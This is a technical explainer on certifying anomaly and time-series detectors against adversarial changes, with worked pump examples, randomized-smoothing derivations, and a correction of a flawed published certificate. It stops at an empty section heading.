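# Certified adversarial robustness for anomaly and time-series detectors

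## What is an anomaly detector, and what does it mean to certify one?

Anomaly detection is finding inputs that do not fit the pattern of the rest. Manufacturers use it to find scratched or leaking parts in camera images. Operators of power grids, water plants and satellites use it to detect faults and break-ins from sensor readings. Labelled examples of faults are scarce, and a new fault may not resemble any earlier one, so engineers often train detectors on normal data alone. A detector gives each new input an anomaly score, a number that is higher for more unusual inputs, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

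Small, deliberate changes to the input can defeat many of these systems. Work on certified robustness tries to rule this out by proof. A certificate gives a radius for one input, and no change to that input smaller than the radius can flip the decision between alarm and no alarm. Most of the theory comes from work on classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. The best-known method there is randomized smoothing, which replaces a model's output at an input with a summary of its outputs on many noisy copies of that input. Its use on detectors trained only on normal data is newer and less settled.

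### Where the score comes from

A reconstruction-based detector learns to reproduce normal data, and its anomaly score is the error between the input and its reproduction. The detector is often an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it. Cao, Lin and Chen (2024) explain in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* that a model trained on normal data usually cannot reproduce an anomaly, so a large error suggests that the input is anomalous.

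Forecast-based detectors predict the next reading from earlier ones and score the gap between prediction and measurement. One example is the Graph Deviation Network (GDN), which also learns which sensors depend on which. Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025), in *Budgeted Adversarial Attack against Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*, explain that GDN takes each sensor's absolute prediction error, subtracts that sensor's median error, divides by the interquartile range so that sensors with widely varying errors do not dominate, and uses the largest result across sensors as the score. They also write that forecasters consistently beat reconstruction-based detectors on benchmarks, but the papers they cite for this are the ones that introduced the two forecasters they attack.

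One-class detectors learn a compact region that contains the normal data, without reproducing or predicting data. For instance, a detector can learn to map every normal input close to one central point, then score a new input by its distance from that point.

For time series, the input is usually a window of T consecutive time steps with C channels (one per sensor), or T × C numbers. The window slides along the recording, and each position gets its own score. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) writes the score of a window x as f(x) and the decision as d(x), which is 1 (alarm) if f(x) exceeds a threshold γ and 0 otherwise. Engineers usually set γ from data they believe to be mostly normal. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) sets it at the 95th percentile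 of the scores on validation data, so about one validation input in twenty triggers an alarm.

For example, a pump might have a pressure sensor and a temperature sensor. A window of four time steps then contains eight numbers (T = 4, C = 2). The readings are standardized, so 0 is the sensor's usual level and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Time step | Pressure | Reproduced pressure | Temperature | Reproduced temperature |
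|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The reproduction misses the pressure by 0.6 at step 3 and by 0.8 at step 4. If the score is the Euclidean norm of the errors, it is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1.0. This is above the threshold of 0.9, so the alarm sounds.

### Two ways to attack it

An evasion attack is a small change to an anomalous input that stops the detector from raising an alarm. A false-alarm attack is a small change to a normal input that triggers one. Liu and colleagues call this an availability attack, because constant false alarms soon make a detector useless. In both cases the change must be small enough that the correct output stays the same. If a faulty pump's reading is changed so much that it describes a healthy pump, the detector can't distinguish it from a normal reading and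 is right not to raise an alarm.

The size of a change is usually measured with an ℓp norm. If δ is the list of changes, one entry for each of the T × C numbers, its ℓp norm is (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). For p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute changes, and for p = 2 it is ordinary length. As p tends to infinity, it approaches the largest absolute change, which is called the ℓ∞ norm.

Suppose an attacker at the pump lowers the pressure reading by 0.06 at step 3 and by 0.08 at step 4, and suppose for simplicity that the reproduction doesn't change. The errors shrink to 0.54 and 0.72, which gives a score of exactly 0.9. The alarm doesn't sound because it needs a score above 0.9. This attack has size 0.14 in ℓ1, 0.10 in ℓ2 and 0.08 in ℓ∞. If the attacker instead raises all eight readings by 0.32 in a healthy window that the detector reproduces perfectly, and the reproduction again doesn't change, the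 alarm sounds. That change has size 0.32 in ℓ∞ but 0.32 × √8 ≈ 0.905 in ℓ2. A small change to many readings can be small in ℓ∞ and large in ℓ2, so a radius is hard to interpret without knowing which norm it uses. In time series, even a slight delay in a signal produces a large ℓp distance. Liu and colleagues therefore use dynamic time warping (DTW) distance, which compares two series after stretching and shifting them to match.

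Cao and colleagues tested such attacks on five image detectors, using pictures of toothbrushes from MVTec AD, a standard collection of images of intact and defective goods. They measured success by AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs falsely flagged as the threshold moves. AUC is also the probability that a randomly drawn anomalous input scores higher than a randomly drawn normal one, so it doesn't depend on any particular threshold. It is 100% for a perfect ranking and 50% for a random one.

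On clean images the five detectors had AUCs between 85.3 and 100. The attack then used the gradient of the anomaly score with respect to the pixels to lower the scores of anomalous images and raise those of normal ones. After every step, it limited the total change at each pixel to 2/255 of the brightness range, which is too small to see. The AUC of all five detectors fell to 0. Random scores would give an AUC of about 50, whereas 0 means that every defective toothbrush ranked below every intact one. This is a worst-case result, because it combines evasion and false-alarm attacks on every test image by someone with full access to the model. A flaw peculiar to one design is an unlikely explanation, since the detectors had quite different designs (only OCR-GAN scores reconstruction; the other four compare features taken from pretrained networks).

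These results date from 2024 and concern images. *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tariq, Le and Woo, 2022) had already found much the same for time series. Its attacks changed each reading by at most 0.1 on standardized data, in both directions, and the performance of some detectors dropped to 0%. One target was the detector that the Korean Aerospace Research Institute runs on telemetry from its KOMPSAT-5 satellite. After the attack, it classed the entire input as anomalous.

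More recent studies show that the weakness has persisted through a few generations of detectors, even when the attacker has less knowledge and control. Xaviar and Ardakanian assume that the attacker cannot alter the monitored sensor, can alter only a limited number of its neighbours, and has no access to the model's parameters. On data from two water testbeds and an air-quality network, they still cut the accuracy of GDN and a successor by 30.62 to 39.16% on average, by hiding true anomalies and triggering false ones. *FEVA-ICS*, by Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues (June 2026), benchmarked 14 detectors for industrial control systems against an attacker who sees only whether an alert appears and must keep the readings physically plausible. Their own attack, which shifts correlated sensors together and is guided only by the detector's responses, consistently did better than attacks prepared on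 a substitute model.

### Surviving attacks, and proof

One way to defend a detector is to train it against attacks. In *ARTA* (2026), for example, a detector is trained jointly with a generator. The generator looks for small changes at a few points in time that raise the anomaly score most, and the detector is trained to stay stable under them. The resulting detectors lose performance more gradually than competitors as noise increases. This defence is empirical, meaning that it has worked against the disturbances people have tried, which doesn't show that it will work against others. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that many empirical defences for image classifiers were broken by stronger attacks after publication.

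Tests with random disturbances are even weaker evidence of robustness, as Chebolu and colleagues show on a hydraulic test rig with 17 channels. One of their detectors caught 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel. They then compared ways of altering one or two channels, starting from states the detector had accepted. Changes in a random direction set off the alarm in a median of 95.9% of cases, compared with 36.5% for changes of the same permitted size along the direction to which the detector responds least. Their attacker wants to mislead a second model downstream, a slightly different aim from hiding an existing fault, but any evasion attack exploits the same gap between random and chosen changes.

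A certified defence guarantees that no change to the input below a stated size will alter the detector's output, even if it comes from an attack nobody has thought of yet. Formally, a detector d is certified at input x with radius r if d(x′) = d(x) for every x′ whose ℓp distance from x is less than r. Many certificates are computed from random samples and so hold only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. This means there is at most a 0.1% chance that the sampling produced a wrong certificate, not that 0.1% of attacks succeed.

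The pump is the easiest case for such a proof. If the reproduction never moves, the score is the distance from the window to a fixed point, and by the triangle inequality a change of ℓ2 size s can lower that distance by at most s. The score is 0.1 above the threshold, so no change with an ℓ2 norm below 0.1 can silence the alarm, and the attack above, at exactly 0.1, shows that the radius cannot be any larger. In a real detector the reproduction does move, because a neural network computes it from the altered input, and for a large network it is hard to find a useful bound on how far. Cohen and colleagues report that exact verification had not scaled beyond moderate-sized networks, and that cruder methods gave very loose bounds on expressive ones. When the cruder methods fail to certify an input, an attack on it may or may not exist.

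### Randomized smoothing for a classifier

Randomized smoothing avoids the network's complexity by using only its outputs. Suppose that the pump's owner does have labelled windows, and has trained a base classifier on them that outputs "faulty" or "healthy". Smoothing builds a new classifier from this one. Given a window x, it adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noise level, to each of the eight readings, runs the base classifier on the result, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier outputs the most common answer.

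Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of x gets the answer "faulty", and suppose p is above one half, so that "faulty" is the majority answer. If an attacker changes x by δ, the noisy copies are scattered around x + δ instead, and some answers change. The attack fails if the probability of "faulty" stays above one half, so we need a limit on how much δ can lower this probability.

Cohen and colleagues find the limit by constructing the worst base classifier consistent with p. The region where it answers "faulty" holds a share p of the original cloud of noisy copies and as little as possible of the shifted cloud, so it consists of the points where the ratio of the new density to the old is lowest. For Gaussian noise, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance. The worst region is therefore a half-space, meaning everything behind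 a flat boundary at right angles to δ. (The same reasoning underlies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the classical result on the most powerful statistical test between two hypotheses.) However complicated the network's true decision regions are, its share of "faulty" votes cannot fall faster than it would for this half-space.

With a flat boundary the problem has only one dimension left. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. A half-space that holds a share p of the original cloud has its boundary Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations ahead of x. The attack moves the centre towards that boundary by ‖δ‖₂/σ standard deviations, where ‖δ‖₂ is the ℓ2 norm of the change. The share of "faulty" votes after the attack is thus at least

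Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

and this stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p). That expression is the certified radius.

The derivation doesn't depend on how the base classifier works, so the classifier can be a network of any size. No larger radius can be proved from p alone, because for a half-space classifier with the same p, the prediction flips just beyond that distance. Lecuyer and colleagues had earlier derived a looser guarantee from differential privacy. *Position* (2025) argues mainly that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, but it still rates this worst-case derivation as the best-performing of its kind. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) starts from the same closed-form radius. For more than two classes, the formula becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the winner and the runner-up. With two classes, p_B is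 1 − p_A and the formula reduces to the one above.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling, drawing noisy copies of the input and counting the votes for each class. They use a small batch (100 copies in their experiments) only to guess which class will win, then count the votes for that class in a fresh batch of 100,000. Using the same copies for both steps would bias the estimate in the winner's favor.

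From the count they compute a lower confidence bound on p, a value that the true p exceeds at the chosen level of confidence, and substitute it for p in the formula. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius; otherwise it abstains.

Suppose the pump's owner uses σ = 0.5 and draws 1,000 noisy copies, and the base classifier labels 990 of them "faulty". The owner needs a lower bound on p, because a true p somewhat below 0.99 could easily produce 990 votes. The exact one-sided bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.976, the value of p at which 990 or more votes would occur only once in a thousand such experiments. Since Φ⁻¹(0.976) ≈ 1.98, the certified radius is about 0.99, compared with the 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16 that p = 0.99 would give. So no attacker can turn the smoothed verdict to "healthy" by moving a single reading by 0.98 standard deviations, or by moving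 all eight by 0.34 each. The risk that the sample was unrepresentative and the radius is too large is at most one in a thousand.

The procedure can abstain even when most copies are voted "faulty". With 1,000 copies and the same confidence, "faulty" needs at least 550 votes before the bound exceeds one half. Cohen and colleagues tested prediction without a radius on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies each and on 1% with 10,000. They also note that an attacker can cause abstentions with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, by bringing the vote close to a tie. This is a bigger problem in a control room than for photographs, because somebody has to decide beforehand whether an abstention counts as an alarm. The attacker can cause a false alarm if it does, or prevent an alarm if it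 doesn't.

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it yields a useful radius only if the classifier is mostly right on noisy inputs. An ordinary network has seen no such inputs in training, and in high dimensions almost every noisy copy lies far from the original. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on noisy copies of labelled images. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of images, and on 49% it was right with a certified ℓ2 radius of at least 0.5. Because the images were labelled, the network could learn the correct answer under the noise. An anomaly detector trained on normal data has no examples of noisy anomalies to learn from, and it outputs a score with no upper limit instead of a vote, so Liu and colleagues use percentile smoothing, a variant that takes a chosen percentile of the noisy scores.

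## Does the classifier guarantee carry over to an anomaly score?

The proof behind randomized smoothing bounds how much an average can change when the input changes. It works only if the averaged values have known limits, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes smoothing in general as a way to certify expectations of bounded functions. A classifier's votes meet this condition because each is 0 or 1, but an anomaly score with no upper limit doesn't.

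The operator can deal with this in three ways: apply the threshold to each noisy copy and smooth the yes/no decision by majority vote, assume a range for the score and smooth its mean, or smooth a percentile of the score, such as the median. At a fixed threshold, the vote and the median give the same decisions, and both have the classifier's radius. The mean gives much weaker guarantees, and one published theorem about anomaly detectors is wrong because it uses the mean where only the median works.

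### Smoothing the decision

Once the operator fixes the threshold γ, an anomaly detector is already a two-class classifier, with the classes "alarm" and "no alarm". The theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any such classifier, regardless of its training. So the operator can draw noisy copies x + η of a window x, score each one, and raise an alarm if more than half of the scores exceed γ. Write a for the probability that a noisy copy scores above the threshold:

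a = P[f(x + η) > γ].

If a is above one half, the alarm sounds, and no change with an ℓ2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(a) can turn it off. If a is below one half, there is no alarm, and no change with an ℓ2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(1 − a) can trigger one.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) takes a majority vote of this kind over noisy copies of network-traffic data, but its base model is a classifier. In every comparison, the share of inputs that withstood an attack was higher than the certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper interprets this gap as a sign that its confidence bound, computed from 200 noisy copies, is conservative. That may be so, but the attacks came from a substitute model, and a stronger attack might have narrowed the gap. The two shares also have different denominators, because only certified accuracy includes inputs that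 the classifier got wrong before any attack.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* that a smoothed classifier counts a vote with 51% confidence the same as one with 99%. A vote on anomaly scores discards their size in the same way, so a window whose noisy copies all score just above γ gets the same unanimous vote as one whose copies all score fifty times γ. An operator with ten alarms and time to inspect two would want to know which windows scored far above γ.

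### Smoothing the mean

The obvious number to keep is the mean of the noisy scores. Suppose every score lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and let m be the mean at x. Subtracting l and dividing by u − l turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, so its mean obeys the same bound as a share of votes. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, use this to show that after a change of ℓ2 size r, the mean is still at least

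l + (u − l) · Φ(Φ⁻¹((m − l)/(u − l)) − r/σ).

The upper bound is the same expression with + r/σ. Setting the lower bound equal to γ gives the radius within which an alarm survives:

σ · [Φ⁻¹((m − l)/(u − l)) − Φ⁻¹((γ − l)/(u − l))].

Suppose that scores range from 0 to 100, the threshold is 1, and the noisy copies of a window have a mean score of 3. The certified radius is only σ(Φ⁻¹(0.03) − Φ⁻¹(0.01)) ≈ σ(−1.88 + 2.33) = 0.45σ, even though the window looks clearly anomalous.

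The mean gives a smaller radius because a mean of 3 could come from a very fragile detector that gives 100 to 3% of the noisy copies and 0 to the rest. To silence its alarm, an attacker only has to shift the window until just 1% of the copies score 100. The scores may instead all lie close to 3, but the mean alone doesn't show this. If 99% of the noisy copies score above 1, the vote gives a radius of 2.33σ, about five times the radius from the mean.

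The radius also depends on the assumed upper limit u of the score, even if no score ever comes near it. With the same mean and threshold, the radius is 0.76σ when u is 10 and 0.29σ when u is 10,000, and it shrinks to zero as u grows without limit. If the score has no upper limit, no finite sample can put an upper bound on its mean, because a huge score may be too rare to turn up in the sample.

Kumar and colleagues get a better bound on the mean by using the whole distribution of the noisy scores. Choose levels s₁ < s₂ < … < sₙ, and let pⱼ be the probability that a noisy copy scores at least sⱼ. Whether a copy reaches a given level is a yes/no outcome, so the classifier bound applies to each level separately. Adding up the levels, the mean after the attack is at least

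l + (s₁ − l) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ) + Σ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(pⱼ) − r/σ),

where the sum runs from j = 2 to n. If 99% of the noisy copies score at least 2, a single level is enough to show the difference. With l = 0, the mean stays above 2 · Φ(2.33 − r/σ), which exceeds the threshold of 1 as long as r is below 2.33σ.

They illustrate the gain with a classifier that returns a confidence of 0.55 on every noisy copy. The average alone guarantees that the confidence stays above one half only up to a radius of 0.13σ, whereas the full distribution guarantees it at any radius. On the standard image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the certificates that used the distribution were significantly larger.

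For anomaly scores, this helps only against evasion. The lower bound doesn't depend on the upper limit u, so it holds even for a reconstruction-based detector, whose score can be arbitrarily large. The matching upper bound, which would rule out false alarms, does depend on u. An operator can set u by capping the score, for example by replacing every value above 10 with 10. Capping produces a slightly different base detector, and the proof applies to it in full. If the operator narrows the range further, until only values just below and just above γ remain, the mean becomes equivalent to the vote.

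The full distribution is also harder to estimate than a single share. Kumar and colleagues use an inequality that covers all thresholds at once, and with 1,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence its margin is about 6 percentage points. If 990 copies score at least 2, the lower bound on the true share is 0.928, compared with 0.976 from the exact method for a single threshold. This reduces the radius in the example to 1.46σ.

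### Smoothing a percentile

Chiang and colleagues needed a certificate for object detection, where a network outputs the corner coordinates of a box around each object. Coordinates are numbers and not classes, and the mean gave weak bounds, so they replaced it with a percentile. Liu and colleagues later applied the same definition to anomaly scores. With p as a fraction, the smoothed score is

h_p(x) = sup{s : P[f(x + η) ≤ s] ≤ p},

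which is roughly the value that a share p of the noisy scores don't exceed. At p = 0.5 it is the median.

The percentile lemma limits how far this value can move. If the attacker changes x by δ, and the ℓ2 norm of δ is at most r, then

h_{p₋}(x) ≤ h_p(x + δ) ≤ h_{p₊}(x),

with p₋ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and p₊ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

If the change is half the noise level σ, Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.31 and Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69, so the median score of the altered window lies between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original window's noisy scores. If the change is as large as σ, the median lies between the 16th and 84th percentiles.

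The proof needs only the classifier bound. Let v be the score at percentile p₊, so that a noisy copy of x scores at most v with probability at least p₊. Scoring at most v is a yes/no outcome, so the classifier bound applies, and a change of size r can't lower the probability of that outcome below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₊) − r/σ), which equals p. At least a fraction p of the altered window's noisy copies therefore still score at most v, so their p-th percentile is at most v. The lower bound follows the same way.

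The percentile bound doesn't depend on the limits l and u. It is tight if the noisy scores lie close together around the chosen percentile, and a few enormous scores don't affect it. Chiang and colleagues give the example of noisy outputs with a standard normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit. The bound on the mean then gives no guarantee, but the median can't move by more than r/σ.

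Applying the lemma means drawing noisy copies of the input, sorting their scores, and using the binomial distribution to pick a score slightly further out than the percentile itself. With 1,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the bound for the 69th percentile is about the 737th score instead of the 692nd.

Their results on object detection were modest. Smoothing cut the average precision of the detector YOLOv3, which combines how many objects it finds with how many of its boxes are right, from 48.66% to 32.04% on a standard image collection. They could guarantee an average precision of only 4.18% against changes of ℓ2 size below 0.36. An actual attack reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1%, so they think the guarantee is probably quite loose. An anomaly detector should be easier to certify because it compares one number with one threshold, whereas a certified box needs bounds on four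 coordinates and a label together.

### The median and the vote are the same detector

The median of the noisy scores is above γ when more than half of the scores are above γ. So, except for exact ties, a detector that thresholds the median raises an alarm on the same inputs as one that takes a majority vote.

The radius is also the same. By the lemma, the alarm stays on under a change of size r if the score at percentile Φ(−r/σ) is above γ. This holds if the share of noisy scores at or below γ, which is 1 − a, is smaller than Φ(−r/σ). Solving for r gives r < σΦ⁻¹(a), which is the radius of the vote. So at p = 0.5, percentile smoothing gives the same guarantee as the classifier theorem.

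*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) proves a closely related result for regression, where a model outputs a number. The user specifies which outputs are acceptable and how probable an acceptable output must be under attack. If that probability is 50%, the certified radius equals that of a classifier with the classes "acceptable" and "not acceptable".

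Liu and colleagues use p = 0.5, so they derive their DTW certificate from the same ℓ2 radius that voting would have given. The percentile does have a practical advantage because it still gives the operator a score. The operator can rank alarms by it, state a range within which it must stay under attack, and recompute every radius for a new threshold from the same sorted list.

### Choosing the percentile

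With a general p, the detector raises an alarm if the share of noisy scores at or below γ is less than p. This amounts to a vote in which "alarm" needs more than a share 1 − p of the copies. The same calculation as before gives two radii:

evasion radius = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) + Φ⁻¹(P[score above γ])),

false-alarm radius = σ(Φ⁻¹(P[score at most γ]) − Φ⁻¹(p)).

The probabilities refer to noisy copies of the window in question. A higher p makes alarms harder to silence and easier to trigger.

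For example, at noise level σ = 0.5, a faulty pump window might score above the threshold γ in 90% of its noisy copies, and a healthy window might score at or below γ in 95% of its noisy copies.

| Percentile p | Share of copies above γ needed for an alarm | Evasion radius, faulty window | False-alarm radius, healthy window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | more than 84% | 0.14 | 1.32 |
| 0.50 | more than 50% | 0.64 | 0.82 |
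| 0.84 | more than 16% | 1.14 | 0.33 |

The two radii add up to 1.46 in every row. Moving p from 0.5 to 0.84 reduces the radius of every healthy window that still raises no alarm by about 0.5, and increases the radius of every anomaly that the detector already caught by the same amount. This might be reasonable for an operator who fears a hidden fault much more than a wasted inspection.

Raising p also causes more false alarms when there is no attacker. A healthy window with 30% of its noisy copies above γ raises no alarm at p = 0.5, but it does at p = 0.84. If the operator then raises γ to get back to the old false-alarm rate, some or all of the gain disappears. Suppose the noisy scores of every window follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation s. Going from the median to percentile p then raises every smoothed score by sΦ⁻¹(p), and raising γ by the same amount restores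 every earlier decision and radius. So once the operator readjusts the threshold, p makes a difference only if the noisy scores differ in spread or shape from window to window. They may well differ in practice, but Liu and colleagues tested only p = 0.5.

### An error in a published certificate

Cao and colleagues built AdvRAD, an image anomaly detector that scores reconstruction error using a diffusion model, a network trained on normal images to remove noise step by step. They then extended it with randomized smoothing. Their theorem assumes that a noisy copy of an image scores above the threshold with probability at least p, where p is greater than one half. They conclude that the mean of the noisy scores stays above the threshold for every change to the image with an ℓ2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(p).

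The conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a noisy copy scores 1.1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The condition holds, so the theorem would give a radius of about 0.25σ. But the mean score is 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.66, which is below the threshold even without an attack. When a majority of scores are above the threshold, the median is also above it, but the mean is not necessarily.

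The theorem's claim about normal images also fails. If a noisy copy scores 0.5 with probability 0.95 and 20 with probability 0.05, most copies score below the threshold of 1, but the mean score is 1.475. This is probably the more realistic failure for AdvRAD, because its score is a maximum over all pixels of a quantity built from squared errors, which can easily be very high for a few noisy copies. The mistake is harder to spot because the theorem uses the same symbol, δ, for the smoothing noise and the attack.

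Replacing "mean" with "median" corrects the statement, which then becomes the classifier theorem applied to the decision, with the same condition and radius. The experiments also need correcting, because Cao and colleagues took the decisions from the mean and the radii from the vote. They report a certified AUC (a worst-case version of AUC) of 98.2% for pictures of a metal grid at an ℓ2 radius of 0.2, but this figure is unproven for the detector they describe. Even if an image's mean and median scores lie on the same side of the threshold, an attack within the radius might push the mean across it. Recomputing the figures with the median would only require sorting the existing scores, without making new noisy copies. If those scores are roughly symmetric around their mean, the figures may hardly change.

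### Averages that discard the extremes

Rekavandi and colleagues use smoothed scores between the mean and the median. They sort the n noisy outputs, discard a fraction α at each end, and average the rest. The result is the mean when α = 0 and approaches the median as α approaches one half.

For an anomaly detector, suppose each noisy copy scores above γ with probability q. If at most αn of the n scores are at or below γ, trimming removes all of them and the trimmed mean is above γ. The chance of this is a binomial probability. With 50 copies and q = 0.9, it is 0.94 for α = 0.15 and 0.99 for α = 0.2. Without trimming, a single very low score could pull the mean below γ, so the guarantee requires all 50 scores to be above γ, which has probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

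To get a radius, the user chooses a probability P with which the trimmed mean must still be on the right side under attack. If q* is the smallest q that achieves this, the radius is

σ(Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(q*)).

This describes the detector that the operator runs, with n noisy copies, whereas the percentile lemma is about an exact percentile that the operator can only estimate. With many copies, q* is close to 1 − α. At α = 0.2, the faulty pump window's evasion radius would be about 0.22 instead of 0.64, and the healthy window's false-alarm radius about 0.40 instead of 0.82. Changing p moves protection from one kind of window to the other, but both certified radii shrink when the detector trims less than the median does. Rekavandi and colleagues present α as a way to balance robustness against utility, so the smaller radii may come with better accuracy.

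Later work on regression suggests that heavy trimming is often better. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) uses trimmed smoothing as a baseline, with α = 0.35 and α = 0.49. The value closer to the median, 0.49, did best at the method's best noise level, although 0.35 was sometimes better at other levels. The paper also notes that the published implementation measures how far an attack moves the output from the unsmoothed model's prediction, not the smoothed one. This choice doesn't arise for a detector that compares its smoothed score with a fixed γ. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) extends trimming to outputs that fall into several separate groups, and also finds that more trimming makes the guaranteed probability rise much faster, because it removes outliers from the average.

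### What missing labels change

None of these proofs uses a label. Liu and colleagues state their theorem for any deterministic or random score function, and Cohen's theorem doesn't depend on which class is correct. A certificate proves that a decision is stable, but a wrong decision can be equally stable.

A detector's decisions can be provably stable even when it ranks anomalies poorly. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues smoothed COUTA, a one-class detector, and ran it on credit-card transactions. Of the test inputs, 99.86% had a certified radius above zero, so nearly every decision was provably stable. But the AUC fell from 90% before smoothing to 30%, which is worse than chance.

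The lack of labels does matter when the operator sets the threshold γ. With only normal data, the operator can choose γ to fix the false-alarm rate but can't measure how many anomalies the detector then misses. Choosing p is also hard without labeled anomalies, since the benefit of a higher p depends on how anomalies score under noise. The operator has to set γ on smoothed scores, because noise changes the scores of normal windows too. If γ is the 95th percentile of the clean scores, the false-alarm rate may be far from 5% once smoothing is applied.

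Labels also matter in training, because an engineer without labelled anomalies can train the detector only on noisy normal data. Cao and colleagues similarly point out that adversarial training can protect only the normal class if there are no anomalies to train on.

An alternative is to put a denoiser in front of the unmodified detector. The proof still holds because the denoiser and detector together count as the base model. Chiang and colleagues found the denoiser essential. Without it, the average precision of their best smoothed object detector fell from 32.04% to 9.49%, and its certified average precision fell from 4.18% to 0.44%. Liu and colleagues also include a denoising step, which lets them smooth existing detectors without retraining. With an anomaly detector, however, the denoiser may remove the anomaly along with the noise.

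## What does added noise do to a reconstruction-based detector?

Randomized smoothing needs decisions that stay the same under noise, but a reconstruction-based detector gives a high score to anything unlike normal data, including noise. Smoothing therefore raises the score of every window, and an anomaly has to score higher than a normal window with noise added.

### A linear autoencoder under noise

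A short calculation gives the size of the effect for a linear autoencoder. A window can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the window. The autoencoder reproduces the part of the window that lies along a few directions in which normal data vary, and it discards the residual, which is the part along the other q directions. Here a denotes the length of the residual (in the previous section, a was a probability), and the score is a².

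Smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number. The autoencoder reproduces the noise along the directions it keeps, so this noise doesn't affect the score. Along the discarded directions the noise adds a random vector ε to the residual r, and the score becomes

‖r + ε‖² = a² + 2r·ε + ‖ε‖².

The middle term has mean 0 and variance 4a²σ². The last term is a sum of q squared Gaussian values, so it has mean σ²q and variance 2σ⁴q. The two terms are uncorrelated, so the noisy scores have mean a² + σ²q and standard deviation σ√(2σ²q + 4a²).

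Now suppose the threshold lies a margin m above the noise mean, at γ = σ²q + m. The score is a sum of many independent terms, so its distribution is roughly normal, and a noisy copy scores above γ with probability of about

Φ((a² − m) / (σ√(2σ²q + 4a²))).

The evasion radius is σ times Φ⁻¹ of this probability, which gives

(a² − m) / √(2σ²q + 4a²).

Liu and colleagues use a default window of 50 time steps and a default noise level of σ = 0.5. With one sensor and an autoencoder that keeps 5 directions, q is 45. An anomaly with a residual of length 3 scores 9 without noise. The noise adds 11.25 on average, which is more than the anomaly contributes. With m = 3, the certified radius is 6/√58.5 ≈ 0.78.

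This example uses a normal approximation. The exact distribution is slightly skewed and gives a radius of about 0.84. In practice the operator would estimate the probability by sampling, and no detector based on a deep network is linear. Even in this linear example, the certificate understates the detector's robustness. The median noisy score doesn't fall to the threshold until an attacker has shortened the residual by about 1.2. The certificate can't prove this because it is calculated only from the share of noisy copies that score above the threshold and doesn't use the autoencoder's linearity.

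### Resetting the threshold

Suppose the operator had set the threshold at 3 on clean data and did not adjust it for the noise. A normal window, with a residual of 0, has noisy scores of around 11.25 with a standard deviation of 2.4. Nearly every noisy copy scores above 3, so the smoothed detector raises an alarm on every window. These false alarms would also be certified. If all of 1,000 noisy copies score above the threshold, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence is about 1.23, larger than the radius for the real anomaly in the example.

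With the threshold at 14.25, the normal window no longer raises an alarm, and its false-alarm radius is m/√(2σ²q) = 3/√22.5 ≈ 0.63. A larger m would increase this radius and reduce the anomaly's.

For the linear autoencoder, the operator could simply add 11.25 to the old threshold, because noise raises every window's median score by almost the same amount. With a neural network, noise may affect the score much more in some windows than in others, so the operator has to set γ from the smoothed scores of many normal windows.

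The threshold should be set on windows the detector did not see in training. *SurvAD* (Zhang, 2026) reports pixel scores for DeCo-Diff, a diffusion-based image anomaly detector. The 99.9th percentile averaged 8.4 on normal training images, 22.3 on normal images held out from training, and 24.4 on normal test images. A threshold set on training images would therefore be much too low, even without smoothing.

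### Three time-series detectors compared

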